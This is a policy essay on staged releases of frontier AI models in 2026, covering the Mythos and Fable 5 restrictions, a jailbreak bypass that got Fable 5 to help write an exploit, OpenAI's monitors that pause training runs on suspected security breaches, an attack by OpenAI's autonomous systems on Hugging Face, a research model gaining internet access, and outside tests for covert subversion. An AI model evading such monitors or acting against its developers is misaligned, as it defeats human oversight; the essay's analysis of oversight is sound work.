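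Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two decisions. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. The model passed, and staff use began on 24 February. Anthropic then decided against general release because of the model's hacking ability. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this decision.

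Anthropic changed the release because of what it learned about the model, which can't be shown for most of the other cases. But it held the release on judgment, without a rule, and could end the hold the same way. Anthropic admits in the card that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgment, because the model gets top marks on many of the tests with objective scores. Late in the evaluation, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

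Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45. The update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), is the fullest published result from any of the six releases. Partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 such flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

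These figures measure how useful the model was to defenders, not whether a partner misused it, lost control of it or let someone else gain access. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) is unimpressed even by the usefulness figures. He complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

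The evidence in Anthropic's update is against Schneier on that last point. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two Firefox versions were different software, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Schneier's point about the details is stronger, though Anthropic has a fair excuse, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

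For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the flaw's description and kept the description itself private. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When Anthropic later releases a description, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written it by April. A laboratory could use the same method to commit to a release plan that it considers too sensitive to publish, such as one containing thresholds for hacking ability.

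Anthropic intended the restriction to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool, so the share of serious flaws patched would have been a reasonable criterion for ending it. In May, 75 of 530 (14%) had been patched, partly because volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic instead wrote that general release would follow "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need", but gave no test that the safeguards would have to pass.

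The partners still gained a head start on attackers, who would have received the tool on the same day as the partners if it had been released publicly in April. Even 75 patches to widely used open-source software are useful, and the partners were also fixing their own code.

### Three restrictions in June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft had proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models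 the scheme covered. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

California's rules for driverless cars set a minimum distance and this order sets a maximum time, but neither sets a pass mark. The benchmark may well include a number, but that number determines only which models get a review. A developer that takes part can learn something from the government's tests, but it can go ahead whatever the results.

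Within ten days the government acted much more forcefully under different powers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, 18 days after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to trusted partners, but adds classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone that day.

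According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic defended the release by saying that testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is close to a testable claim. Anthropic also said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist, but it had not agreed with the government on which kind would justify withdrawal, so when someone found a narrow one, Anthropic called it minor and the government treated it as an emergency.

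Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. This is good evidence that the bypass added little to what attackers could already do, because it compares Fable 5 with the tools available without it. The evidence would have been more persuasive if a neutral tester had run the comparison and its terms had been agreed beforehand. The government has not published its own account.

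Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested. Supporting a claim of 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a failure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

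Four days earlier, the government had let Anthropic begin restoring access to Mythos 5, starting with roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organizations, which it did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) comes closer than the other announcements to describing an experiment. OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get normal work done. Trusted partners can help with the question about normal work, since they will complain if the model keeps refusing reasonable requests. But they can't stand in for attackers, so OpenAI tested the safeguards against misuse mainly through red-teaming, including an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took more than 700,000 hours of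 processor time.

OpenAI set no limit on wrongful refusals or successful misuse. It also announced at the start that it planned a general release "in the coming weeks", which left the preview little chance of changing the outcome. Quartz (2026) reported that the release came on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The accidental wiping of users' home directories came to light afterwards. The twenty organizations in the preview could have missed such a rare fault in 13 days even if they had been looking for it.

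| Restriction | Began | Eased | What came before the change | Condition stated at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone | 12 June | 1 July, for everyone | A classifier that blocks the reported bypass | None public |
| Mythos 5 withdrawn from everyone | 12 June | 26 June, for about 100 US organizations | Government approval | None public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited to about 20 organizations | 26 June | 9 July, for everyone | Government approval | None public |

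An outsider could not have worked out beforehand, in any of the three cases, what evidence would end the restriction. California's regulator also has wide discretion, but its rules at least define the "imminent hazard" that justifies an immediate suspension. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored low on at least the first. So far the proposal specifies a response only for the most severe class, for which Anthropic would start deploying countermeasures at once. It could become a stopping rule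 if it required a response at each level, with the developer withdrawing the model at one of them.

The June restrictions show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours. They also limited Sol to a small group of users while the government tested it. The harm they caused is easier to see than any harm they prevented, especially for the customers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days over a bypass that was unnecessary because weaker models could already do the same thing.

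### Astra and OpenAI's review gates

On 7 August, while still developing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI defines critical as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. The company slowed development and tightened security before it knew whether the model had this ability, in effect assuming danger until the evidence showed otherwise.

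OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI also introduced the clearest stopping rule in any of the six cases. Automated monitors watch training runs and tests in which capable models use tools, and all other use of Astra with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

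A doubtful case therefore leads to a pause, whereas under LinkedIn's rule for new features it led to a wider release. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. A response can take an hour, because OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitors raising a concern, and the teams then have another 30. A model with critical hacking ability could do a lot of damage in that time, so the rule depends on the isolated systems in which OpenAI runs such models. The rule covers the company's internal work, and OpenAI announced no equivalent for Astra's public release, such as a rate of harmful sessions at which it would withdraw the model.

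That release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organizations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users, would get the model first and paying subscribers "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI phased the release to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities first.

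A few days is a short head start for that purpose, since serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. The gap between the two groups of users also ended on a schedule rather than when a criterion was met. Limiting permissions gave stronger protection. OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers even after others got the model, and that limit can last as long as it is needed.

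OpenAI has given less detail on who weighs such evidence than on the security measures themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rules for severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI can release a model with high or critical capability once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but people could reasonably disagree about whether Astra met that standard in September.

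Later that month a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's changes. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This shortens the last step in stopping a job, but people or monitors still have to notice the problem first. OpenAI also now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

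Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before staff used it because the company had concerns about that model. OpenAI has made this kind of review routine, so it doesn't depend on anyone first having concerns about a model.

OpenAI bases its decisions partly on safety cases, like those that California requires for driverless cars. A safety case can rest on a general judgment that the risk is acceptable, or it can include a prediction. Before staff use, for example, the prediction could be that the model will attempt an unauthorized action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. The first 3,000 staff sessions would be enough to test that prediction, and the second review could start from the result.

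## What a laboratory would have to change

OpenAI now reviews a model before staff use it and again before release, so it already has the decision points for an experiment. To run an experiment between those reviews, a laboratory also needs people with defined jobs, a record that it can't alter and enough time. Most of these changes cost little money. The laboratory mainly gives up the freedom to decide what a result means after seeing it.

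### An owner, a dated record and fixed measures

One named person should write the protocol, approve every change to it and sign the final report. In clinical trials, this person is the principal investigator. AI laboratories tend to give the job to groups. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 survey of company policies, reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to company leaders and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, any of three councils might approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Groups can weigh evidence well, but no single member has to explain why the protocol changed, for example when a grading rule is revised partway through the deployment.

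In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer one tool for this, a matrix of each person's responsibilities at every stage of an AI system's life. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, both much simpler than a frontier model. An owner costs the laboratory one senior salary for several months. The owner's bonus also shouldn't depend on the launch date, which may be harder to arrange.

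The owner then files the protocol in a registry outside the company, as OpenAI's researchers did with their GPT-5.4 forecasts. Filing takes a day or two. Getting the product, legal and safety teams to agree on a number could take weeks, but otherwise they would have the same argument after the results came in, while a launch waited.

The measures have to stay fixed as well. OpenAI partly does this already in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws. The framework describes test scores, set in advance, that may show a model has reached a higher tier of risk. OpenAI then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has. The measures also have to remain usable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lost comparisons when an old simulation or grader was no longer available. For the invented email assistant, the company would have to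 keep the old graders running for about four months, long enough for the main stage and one repeat, though engineers could still add a better grader alongside them.

### Who judges incidents and who can stop the stage

Two reviewers who don't know which version was running should confirm each incident. The FDA's 2008 diabetes standard required drug companies to arrange a similar review of heart attacks. The cost depends almost entirely on how often the automatic detector raises false alarms. The assistant's main stage has about 200,000 sessions, including the comparison group. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of them, and each of two reviewers needs 20 minutes per case, the company pays for 4,000 hours of work, or about two people for a year. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the reviewers need about 130 hours.

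Reviewers may recognize the new version from its writing style. To prevent this, the company can show them only the user's request and a neutral list of what the agent did, since the agent's wording rarely matters to whether it had permission to delete a file. The company can also ask reviewers to guess which version they are reviewing. If they are right much more than half the time, they aren't blinded.

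Someone outside the launch team should have the authority to stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies already set conditions for halting deployment when safeguards are inadequate. For its internal work, OpenAI goes further and expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity unless they can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. Releases need the same rule, with someone on call at weekends. OpenAI's staff had recognized GPT-4o's flattery by a Sunday and started the rollback on Monday.

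The person on call must be able to stop the stage without first persuading the launch team, who can appeal afterwards. California works this way with driverless cars, where an appeal doesn't lift an immediate suspension. Some stops will be needless. If the assistant is as safe as the company expects, its protocol will still stop about 3% of main stages.

### Time to fail, and a promise to publish

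A stage is unlikely to fail once the developer has announced the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave Apollo Research, an outside tester, only three days with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

This change would delay releases the most. The assistant's main stage takes at least 54 days, and OpenAI began releasing Astra 56 days after Sol's general release. A laboratory working at that speed would finish testing one model as it launched the next. Running 10,000 sessions a day instead of 2,500 could cut the stage to 24 days, including the 14-day wait for slow harms, but four times as many sessions would then take place while reviewers confirmed an incident. The schedule should also leave room for at least one repeat, because an assistant as safe as expected still has an 11% chance of not passing the first time.

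Before the stage opens, the laboratory should also set a date for publishing the results, whatever they are. OpenAI published its GPT-5.4 study even though the main hypothesis failed, while Anthropic published no results from its Claude for Chrome pilot. Writing the report takes little work, since the protocol already specifies its contents. The main drawback for the laboratory is that competitors, journalists and lawyers will read it. Drug companies often leave promised studies unfinished once a product is on sale, so a promise to publish is more credible if someone outside the company already has the data.

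### How independent are OpenAI's embedded assessors?

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems after details emerged of an attack by the company's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

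| Assessor | What it will examine | Access announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Versions of the model from during the run, with training, test and monitoring records |
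| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What the model's internal workings show during training | Its own researchers and software, working mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is much earlier access than outsiders used to get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Use by the laboratory's own staff can also be dangerous, so an assessor who arrives just before public release has missed at least one stage that carries risk.

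The publication terms have also improved. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Apollo can now publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

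But OpenAI still controls what the assessors see. It approves Transluce's individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a bad result from staff use would reach the board committee but not the public, unless OpenAI later released the model. Conversations with employees are even more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

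Apollo also cannot publish what employees say in conversation without a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation. At Cruise, many employees knew about the dragging before the regulator did, and an assessor who can speak only to approved employees could miss the same kind of fact. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded assessment has no standards yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

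Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. His assessment seems fair on the published terms, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

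A medical monitoring committee isn't fully independent either, since the drug company usually appoints and pays its members. Its strength is that it sees the results on fixed dates, while its advice can still change the trial. OpenAI's assessors have a stronger right to publish than most such committees, but they investigate for a fixed period and use records that OpenAI selects. Transluce's terms don't allow it to halt or delay a release, nor do they require the next stage of a release to wait for its report.

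A laboratory could combine the two. For each major release, it could appoint a committee of three to five outsiders, send them every confirmed incident, listed by version, and let them pause a stage on their own authority, as in the assistant's protocol. Embedded assessors could check that the incident feed was complete. Committee members would spend a few days a month on this work. The laboratory would find it harder to accept that outsiders could interrupt a launch.

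### A safety case with claims that can fail

Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers a system in one particular context. Each stage of a release is a new context because it brings different users or permissions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts giving a system to only certain users as deployment, so a developer can write a case for one stage at a time.

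To make the case testable, the developer breaks it into claims and names the result that would block the next stage. For the email assistant, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Test | Result that blocks the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| The software check stops unapproved deletions | 300 planted attempts, before staff use | Any attempt gets through |
| The assistant rarely attempts unauthorized actions | 10,000 sessions with the outside group | Two or more sessions with an attempt |
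| The detector finds at least 92% of events | 300 planted cases, before the main stage | More than 15 missed |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions contain an unauthorized action | 100,000 sessions in the main stage | More than four events, or an early stop |

After each stage, the owner replaces the forecast with the result and checks every claim that depended on it. If a weekly test shows that the detector's performance has fallen to 60%, the last claim loses its support, even if the number of observed events hasn't risen. The main advantage of writing the argument out is that it reveals this problem, which a simple pass mark would not reveal.

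When an argument is long, a team that gets a bad result can easily change an underlying assumption and keep the conclusion. The developer should therefore be free to add claims at a gate between stages, but should remove or loosen a claim only with a dated explanation, and should then test the revised argument on new sessions.

OpenAI already has a place to record hypotheses about a deployment. Its governance framework says the company documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. More than four confirmed unauthorized actions in the first 100,000 sessions would be such a condition. The framework covers only severe risks, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have to extend the practice to ordinary harms like deleted files.

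Apollo's assessment will also test something close to a predeclared claim, that models have not attempted to subvert human control during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim, but finding none would only support an upper limit on how often attempts occur. That limit depends on how much Apollo could examine. If Apollo searched 30,000 independent sessions with a method that catches 80% of attempts and found nothing, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 8,000 sessions.

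### Asking the people in the experiment

People who join a beta test usually learn that the product is unfinished, as the first Claude for Chrome users did. OpenAI's service terms have offered beta features "as is", for testing and evaluation, without a warranty, which protects the company more than it informs the user. People in an ordinary A/B test, like the one before the GPT-4o update, generally get no separate notice.

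European law requires more, but only for some systems. Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs real-world tests, before market release, of the high-risk systems the Act lists, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to object in countries that accept silence as approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test.

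Article 61 requires people's consent before they take part. They must first receive clear information about the test's purpose, its length, any likely inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The provider must document their consent and give them a copy. Police may test without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, provided the test does not harm the subjects. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would extend this kind of testing to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and postpone the main duties on high-risk systems.

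Most chatbots and email agents fall outside these articles, but the articles are a useful standard for a staged release. The assistant would struggle to meet the condition on reversing decisions, because recipients will already have read some of its messages. The users' consent also doesn't cover the recipients, so the company should compensate both customers and outsiders for their losses.

A laboratory might worry that telling users about an experiment will anger them more than quietly launching the product, and there is evidence for this. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering subjects from healthcare to the design of self-driving cars. People often rated a randomized comparison of two policies as inappropriate even when they would have accepted either policy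 for everyone without a test. Some seemed to think that treating half a population differently requires consent but changing things for everyone does not. Others assumed that experts should already know what works. Neither belief fully explained the effect, and it was as strong among people with more education.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute this in *Critical Condition*. Across six studies of corporate experiments, they found that people accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, and disliked it no more than its worst policy. The two teams used different scenarios and questions, so people probably object to experiments as such in some settings and not in others. Before an experiment, a laboratory can check whether users would object to everyone getting the new version. If they would, the findings in *Critical Condition* suggest that randomizing won't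 make it acceptable.

Asking for volunteers and then assigning them at random respects consent and keeps the comparison fair. But if one customer in ten agrees, the email company must ask 500,000 people to fill two groups of 25,000. The volunteers may also be more skilled or more forgiving than everyone else, so the company would have to check the failure rate again as it opened the assistant to people who hadn't volunteered.

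### What the law already makes developers disclose

The European Union's voluntary code for the most capable models suggests expanding access gradually, limiting it to vetted users, or holding back a model's weights at first. It doesn't require any of these in every release, but signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they judge the risk acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same words because it describes how the company meets this requirement. A release protocol would fit naturally in the report, but the code doesn't require harm rates or stopping rules.

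California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, how they review safeguards before deployment, and how they use outside assessors. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the law, so a developer could give the model to a small test group before publishing the summary.

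New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires developers to publish what they expect to happen at each stage of a release, or what happened afterwards. A company could comply with both laws and still release an email agent that deletes the wrong file in 1 of every 100 sessions.

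### Objections

The strongest practical objection to these changes is that a careful laboratory will lose customers to a careless one, which will then set the pace of releases. Users also lose something when a safer or more useful model is delayed, though how much depends on the change. A slightly better chatbot with the same permissions could pass through a short stage with heavy traffic, while an agent that can newly make payments needs the full protocol. When two laboratories are only weeks apart, a voluntary rule probably won't last long unless both follow it or the law makes it mandatory.

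**Legal exposure.** A company's lawyers may prefer not to write down that it will tolerate 1 harmful session in 10,000, because a plaintiff could show the number to a jury. California's law adds to this fear by penalizing false statements about following a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A vague framework is harder to break. But saying nothing is poor protection, since courts can order a company to hand over the messages in which its staff discussed the danger. The company will have a stronger defense if it can also show that it set a limit, measured against it and stopped when it should have. Legislators could strengthen the incentive to set limits by reducing penalties for developers that promptly report their own breaches.

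A public protocol can help attackers by revealing how many failed attacks a laboratory will overlook, or which abilities its filters don't cover. It could also help someone sabotage a release. Anyone who knew that three bad sessions among the first 15,500 would stop the assistant's release could join the test and cause three. Reviewing each case would catch some of these attempts, but a laboratory has little reason to publish the stopping thresholds while the stage is running.

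Sealed registration solves most of this. The laboratory publishes only a hash of the protocol until the stage is over, as Anthropic did with unpatched flaws. It should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short list of likely thresholds and check each against the hash. A laboratory could still cheat by sealing ten protocols and opening only the most flattering. A registry can prevent that by accepting one protocol per stage, numbering them publicly and requiring the laboratory to open each by a fixed date.

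The changes above don't stop a company from setting a limit it is almost certain to meet. A company that expects 1 bad session in 40,000 could set its limit at 1 in 1,000. At five million sessions a month, it could then harm 5,000 users a month without breaking its own rule. Publishing the forecast next to the limit makes the gap easy to see. Someone other than the launch team can also set the limit, based on the current system's record. A company could still end up with a lax limit, but these measures would expose it.

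Because the field moves fast, a protocol written in March may test for the wrong thing by June, but the laboratory can revise it at the next gate. SB 53 similarly lets developers change whole frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The bigger danger is that staff learn to complete the paperwork without thinking carefully about the test. A shared template makes protocols more consistent but slightly worsens this problem.

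Templates exist for related tasks. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that smaller developers can fill in, and Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A template for releases would need little more than the entries in the assistant's protocol, and readers would easily notice if a laboratory left "stopping rule" blank. Sharing a blank form carries less legal risk for competitors than agreeing on limits or launch dates.

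A regulator could also hold the protocols. The AI Office already receives confidential reports on models, and national authorities receive the testing plans for high-risk systems. The regulator would compare each result with the filed plan and announce whether the developer had kept to it, without publishing anything useful to attackers. It would need staff who can tell a sound test from a weak one, and the public would have to trust their judgment. It would also see the limits that every developer chose for the same harm, which no single laboratory can, and could ask why one company's limit was ten times looser than the rest.
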